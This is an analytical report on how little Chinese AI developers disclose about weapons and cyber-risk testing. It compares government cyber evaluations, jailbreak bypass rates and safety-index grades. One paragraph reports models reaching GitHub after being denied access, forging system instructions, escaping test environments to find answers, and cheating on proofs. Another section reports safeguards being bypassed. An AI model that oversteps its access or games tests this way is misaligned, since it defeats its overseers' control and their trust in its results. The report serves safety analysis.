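In the table, a dash means no reported disclosure.

| Company | Weapons tests | Cyber tests | Outside testing | Safeguards other than refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Claimed in 2025, no results | Published scores for GLM-5.3 | None commissioned, by its 2026 survey answer; vetted partners tested GLM-5.3 that August | Delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks |
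| DeepSeek | – | Reported, no results | – | – |
| Alibaba | – | – | – | Withheld its latest flagship's weights |
| Moonshot | – | – | In talks with a security company that broke its safeguards | Reduced offensive cyber skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| MiniMax | – | – | – | – |

### What the companies do disclose

Zhipu came closest to publishing a dangerous-capability evaluation when it launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, but it presented the results as an achievement. It claimed that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test based on real-world security problems, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). It also reported finding 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity and some that were about 40 years old. GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other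 security benchmarks.

Zhipu released the model in stages, holding back the weights for two weeks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company then published all 320 billion parameters under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify them with almost no conditions.

Other companies have been more open about models misbehaving than about people misusing them. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reviews the technical papers that Chinese developers published in 2026. DeepSeek was the most forthcoming, disclosing that a model had reached the code-sharing site GitHub after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Alibaba compared its Qwen3.8 with rivals' models and found that both Qwen3.8 and GLM-5.3 tried to leave their test environments to look for answers. Moonshot admitted that Kimi K3 sometimes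 crashed its systems during training. MiniMax discussed cheating on mathematical proofs and chatbot tasks but didn't say whether its models had tried to leave a test environment.

These results are unflattering, so embarrassment can't be the only thing keeping companies from publishing misuse tests. Developers also have a practical reason to study misbehaviour, because a model that cheats during training doesn't learn what they intended. A customer who uses the finished model to write malware doesn't cause them the same problem.

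### The retreat from offensive cyber skills

By November 2026, some Chinese companies had started limiting how much their models could help attackers. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weaker offensive cyber skills and better defensive ones. Alibaba also kept the weights of its latest flagship private, a large change for a company whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world.

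The government is the most likely cause. In October, the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. A model on a public download site reaches foreign users immediately, so its developer would have good reason to remove those skills first. But two months before the proposal, Zhipu had already delayed GLM-5.3, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, has said publicly that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, will be strong enough to do harm.

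Removing attack material from training data fits Tse and colleagues' advice on open-weight models. To show that the removal worked, a company would need to publish test results from before and after it, preferably including results for a copy of the model that its staff had tried to retrain for hacking.

### The July 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's index compares nine companies, three of them Chinese. A score of 4.3 would be an A+.

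| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded the companies, each covering the areas they knew best. The overall score averages the six area scores. Risk assessment is the most relevant area here because it covers what companies have done rather than what they have promised. Its indicators include dangerous-capability evaluations, efforts to draw out a model's full abilities, uplift trials with human participants, and independent testing before release.

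The institute concludes that each of the three Chinese companies' ratings "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". The grades for Zhipu and Alibaba fit this conclusion well. Both got a C- for current harms, ahead of Meta. That area relies heavily on benchmarks of harmful or untrustworthy answers, and these benchmarks resemble the tests in China's generative AI standard. The standard has no weapons test, and all three companies got an F for risk assessment.

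Zhipu scored nearly twice as much as DeepSeek even though both face the same rules, so regulation can't explain the difference. The institute gave all three companies identically worded recommendations, so its judgement may be less specific to each company than it looks.

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), credited Zhipu for sharing more about how it assesses risk. In the next edition, Zhipu's overall grade fell from D to D-, and DeepSeek's fell from D to F.

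The F grades are better evidence that the companies disclose little than that their safety practices are poor. The institute relies mainly on public information and acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Of the three companies, only Zhipu answered the institute's survey, and the institute can't check the answers. The index also covers evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before Zhipu published its GLM-5.3 cyber scores, and leaves out Moonshot and MiniMax.

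The institute tried to treat Chinese companies fairly. It gave the graders a guide to Chinese regulation, and one of the seven graders, Yi Zeng, runs a safety institute in Beijing. The ranking is also hard to dismiss as simply anti-Chinese because Mistral, a French company, came last.

### How far behind are the models?

Two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain (UK AISI), have repeatedly tested Chinese models. Both estimate how far a Chinese model trails American ones by finding the earlier American model that performs about as well.

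| Chinese model | Tester and subject | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects combined | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
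| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |

UK AISI published its estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. The 70 short tasks covered skills such as finding flaws, exploiting websites and breaking codes. They ranged from problems for technically minded beginners to eight for people with more than ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. UK AISI had previously measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the new range of 4 to 7 months suggests that open-weight models are catching up.

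For the longer test, UK AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't the strongest cyber model of its time. The headline range of 4 to 7 months therefore seems to understate how far DeepSeek is behind on long attacks.

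But a full run with DeepSeek's model cost an estimated $1.19, compared with about $85 for either Opus model, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus.

CAISI combined nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics to get its 8-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its statistical model gives each AI model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance of success is

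pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

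The cyber part of that evaluation used 285 difficult hacking challenges. GPT-5.5 solved 71%, Opus 4.6 solved 46%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved an estimated 32%, based on a sample of the challenges. V4 Pro had scored about the same as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, which is a good reason not to rely on developers' published results alone.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) finds, as UK AISI did, that GLM-5.2's cyber skills are similar to those of Opus 4.6. It also finds that the model's overall capabilities are on par with those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

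### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Comparing Chinese models with an older American one is useful, but attackers care about what the newest Chinese model can do. Two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large gains on cyber tasks in April 2026. UK AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would make similar gains.

In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, testers asked Moonshot's model to build working attacks from 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi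 K3 never reached it.

Kimi K3 did better in the simulated network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. The simulation had no active defenders and was designed so that the attack could be completed, so the two institutes conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has initial access.

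The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. Ordinary criminals can't do that, so a public American model may be less useful to them than Kimi K3, even though the American model scored higher.

The Decoder suggests that those safeguards might explain Kimi K3's weakness. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training on outputs from Anthropic's models, which block advanced requests for help with attacks. If Moonshot did so, Kimi K3 would have had few examples of such attacks to learn from. This explanation depends on the accusation being true, and it offers little reassurance about other Chinese models.

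GLM-5.3 appeared a month after Kimi K3 and seems to have closed much of the gap. In Anthropic's tests, it developed working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it around four months behind the leading American systems. The two findings are consistent, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about four months before Zhipu launched GLM-5.3.

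Other testers also found a large improvement. The security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. OpenAI's Astra, however, had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

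### How easily do the safeguards fail?

CAISI first compared Chinese and American safeguards in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones with a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

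CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights rather than through the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The result therefore doesn't reflect any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own chatbot. The test is fair for a downloadable model, since an attacker would also run it without those filters.

DeepSeek has since improved its refusals of direct requests. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports that V4 Pro refused every direct request about CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and other terrorism. A company could publish that result alone as a perfect score, but three attack methods in the same test got past the refusals 98% to 100% of the time and barely reduced the model's usefulness in biology, chemistry or coding.

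The evidence about Zhipu and Moonshot is similar. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards on Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. The safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't stop it from attempting attacks for the British and American testers.

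Ding and Anderson report that CrowdStrike, a security company, found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. This shows that the model is being misused, but not that it made the hackers more capable than they would have been without it.

There is much less evidence about biological weapons. *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026) reports that the security company Mindgard got two Kimi models to explain how to make them, and that Moonshot began an internal review. This shows that the models' refusals failed, but it doesn't show that the instructions would give anyone uplift. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers from its cyber results, and the science benchmarks in CAISI's DeepSeek V4 evaluation measure only general scientific ability.

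### How much to trust the testers

CAISI has a political interest in the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". The same announcement included a warning about depending on foreign AI, which helps American companies promote their products.

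The later evaluations include some safeguards against bias. CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to embarrass DeepSeek.

UK AISI has a closer relationship with Western developers than with Chinese ones. It works directly with companies to find and fix flaws in their models, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, and it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. It may be reluctant to upset companies that give it access, but its most important finding here, that open-weight models are catching up, is unflattering to Google DeepMind.

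Anthropic has the strongest commercial interest because it sells access to closed models and benefits if customers and governments see a cheaper, downloadable rival as reckless. The bypass rates it reports need independent confirmation, though Irregular's results are broadly consistent with them. Anthropic also admits that GLM-5.3's capabilities can help defenders.

### Why do Chinese companies publish so little?

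The best-supported explanation is that no one requires Chinese companies to publish more. SemiAnalysis found that Beijing's binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users. The rules don't require frontier developers to assess or publish risks based on what a model can do. TC260's latest framework describes models that deceive evaluators or hide their abilities, but also imposes no capability-based requirements.

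This explains why Chinese companies can stay silent, but it doesn't explain why they choose to. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the only three of the seven companies assessed that were reporting substantive tests for risks such as biological and cyber terrorism in July 2025, before California passed SB 53. Mistral, which operates under EU law, still got an F for risk assessment a year later.

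Lagging capability is a weaker explanation. The three American companies were reporting weapons tests in mid-2025, when their models were weaker than GLM-5.2 is now, so a Chinese developer that followed their practice at the same level of capability would already be publishing results. The lag is real, though, and a developer might reasonably skip expensive tests on a model that is far behind its rivals.

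The lag may also be smaller in biology than in cyber. DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, scored 38.6% on a virology test on which people averaged 22.6%, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation of *Red Lines*, a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Companies that release their models openly probably have less to disclose, since they have no monitoring of downloaded copies to describe. They may also expect outsiders, who can download the models too, to do the testing. But open release is a reason to test more carefully beforehand, and Meta has published a safety framework despite releasing many downloadable models. Alibaba's decision to keep its flagship model's weights private offers a way to check whether openness was the obstacle to publishing. If it was, Alibaba should now find it easier to publish.

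One case provides direct evidence of political caution. Zhipu published a list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, which it said were all already public. It later removed the list, and now says on its website that it will publish future findings through state databases. Colville concludes that even developers who want to disclose information need the government's permission. China's rules require companies to report serious security incidents to the authorities but not to the public, though he notes that the United States has no general federal disclosure requirement either.

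Commercial caution is a plausible explanation but harder to prove. Zhipu published the cyber scores that made GLM-5.3 look impressive. A result showing that the model could help with a nerve agent would appeal much less to customers, and American critics would use it. *Red Lines* already calls for the US government to publish a security assessment of every major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. But there is no public evidence that a Chinese company has tested a model for weapons misuse and hidden the result for this reason.

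### The five tests

Applied to practice, the five tests ask what a company has visibly done about weapons and cyberattack, whatever it may have signed.

| Test | Zhipu | Alibaba and Moonshot | DeepSeek and MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the hazard | Yes for cyber. Weapons appear only in its survey answers | Partly. Both have reduced offensive cyber skills | No |
| Sets a threshold | No, though it claims to have one in private | No | No |
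| Requires testing against it | No. It published cyber scores without a limit to compare them with | No | No, though DeepSeek has reportedly tested for cyber offence |
| Attaches a consequence | Partly. It delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks | Partly. Alibaba withheld weights and Moonshot reduced cyber skills | No |
| Provides for publication or outside checking | Partly, for cyber only | No | No |

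Zhipu does best of the five companies, and it handles cyber risk better than one would expect from a company without a framework. It measured a dangerous cyber skill, published the scores, let outsiders examine the model and waited before releasing it. None of the five has visibly done anything comparable for biological or chemical weapons.

The missing threshold matters most in Zhipu's case. GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model CAISI had seen, and Zhipu still judged it safe enough to publish. Zhipu may have had good reasons, including the model's usefulness to defenders. But it hasn't disclosed what result would have led it to withhold the weights, so outsiders can't tell whether the two-week evaluation could have stopped the release.
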